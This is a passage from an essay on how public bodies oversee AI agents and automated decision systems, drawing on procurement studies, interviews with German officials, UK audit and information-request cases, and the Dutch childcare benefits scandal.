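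Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation with a supplier but can't support a technical assessment. They recommend combining it with independent audits, trials or tests. The study didn't measure whether public bodies that used the form bought better systems. The researchers worked closely with the Coalition, which if anything makes their criticism of its form more credible.

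A council buying a booking agent could ask the supplier to run it on a copy of the council's calendar, including dates already booked. It could also insist on owning the logs. The supplier would still not have to reveal how it trained the model.

### Why one approval is not enough

Even careful checks before a purchase cover only the agent that the council tested. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public bodies are organised to oversee an agent after they buy it. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed six German officials: three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipality.

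The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of which could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at certain points, such as when they started a project, introduced a new kind of data or added a feature. A unit's involvement generally ended once it had approved the project. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

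This suits a program that does the same thing every day, but an agent may take hundreds of different actions between two approvals, and the unit that approved it can't review each one. Its tools may also access several departments' databases, so no single department sees the whole task. The data protection unit might approve the booking agent's access to hirers' names without knowing that it can delete their entries, while the staff who run the hall know about the deletions but have nobody to ask about the software.

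Relations between the compliance units and project teams were often adversarial too. Some officials said teams cut back their plans before showing them to the units. Officials who had worked in mixed teams, with compliance staff involved throughout, reported more success.

Schmitz and colleagues want the departments that use agents to do more of the daily oversight, with some central coordination. They accept that some central oversight must remain. I think they are right that the departments have the knowledge, but the staff there, like Ana, would be checking an agent they rely on, and many of the officials' colleagues were already overloaded.

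The evidence is limited. All six officials came from an AI course that the first author coordinated, and they mostly described ordinary digital projects. The conclusion about agents is plausible, but it is inferred from those projects.

### Information requests and audit offices

When an authority publishes too little, citizens can request more. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* describes a study of requests to Britain's Department for Work and Pensions about automation in welfare. The requests produced 44 internal documents, but people who accepted the department's first refusal saw less than those who complained to the information regulator. Requests therefore work best for charities and journalists with time to persist.

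One such dispute concerned the register itself. In January 2025 someone asked the DWP which AI tools it planned to register and requested any assessment of why it had not yet complied. The ICO, the information regulator, issued a formal decision on the request.

National audit offices can generally demand a department's papers, while members of the public have to ask for them. They also employ people who can understand the papers, and they report to parliament. In Britain, a 2020 report by the National Audit Office set off a long effort to learn about the Department for Work and Pensions' use of machine learning against benefit fraud. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department released operational details after years of campaigning but heavily redacted the parts on how it collected, processed and shared data.

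Local audit offices can do similar work. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* reported some years ago that Amsterdam's audit office had found that the city had properly checked only one of its algorithms for fairness and lacked a good overview of which ones it used. Audit offices usually can't order a system switched off, so they depend on legislators and the press to act on their findings.

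### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2014 and 2020, a lawyer, an ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament gradually exposed that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud. It had made others repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some owed tens of thousands of euros.

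From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model, not an AI agent, to score applications by their risk of error, and officials then checked those with the highest scores. Being a foreign national could raise an applicant's score. The officials were humans in the loop, but they weren't shown why an application had scored high. Other parts of the scandal had little to do with software. Fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups of parents, and for years the courts accepted the all-or-nothing repayments.

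The lawyer Eva González Pérez began to challenge the authority in 2014, after it stopped payments to parents who used her husband's childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her memo did not become public until 2020. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept reporting on the case, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten repeatedly asked questions about it. When some parents received their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages.

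In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. Although the parents had the right throughout to be given reasons, to see their files and to have a court hearing, outsiders took about six years to establish what had happened.

#### What an agent would change

The model could only rank applications. An agent with access to the payment system could also ask parents for documents, judge their replies, stop the benefit and send the bill. It could do this to thousands of families within days, before any of them had found a lawyer.

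Using an agent would also leave fewer people who might object. Palmen wrote her memo because her job required her to look at how colleagues had handled a case. If an agent handled the cases, the authority would need to pay someone to read a sample of its decisions, and protect that person when they reported problems.

Parents might be better off in one respect if the agent kept a complete log of which rule it applied to each family and when. An auditor could then quickly find everyone with the same problem. But an authority that blacks out paper files could also black out the log.

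The Dutch benefits agency still uses an unregistered algorithm that the national audit office criticised in May 2025, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which relays a report in *de Volkskrant*. The algorithm has a kinder purpose than the old risk model. It identifies parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that the agency can offer help before they fall into debt. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. But the auditors found that staff who look for benefit abuse could read notes of parents' conversations with their helpers.
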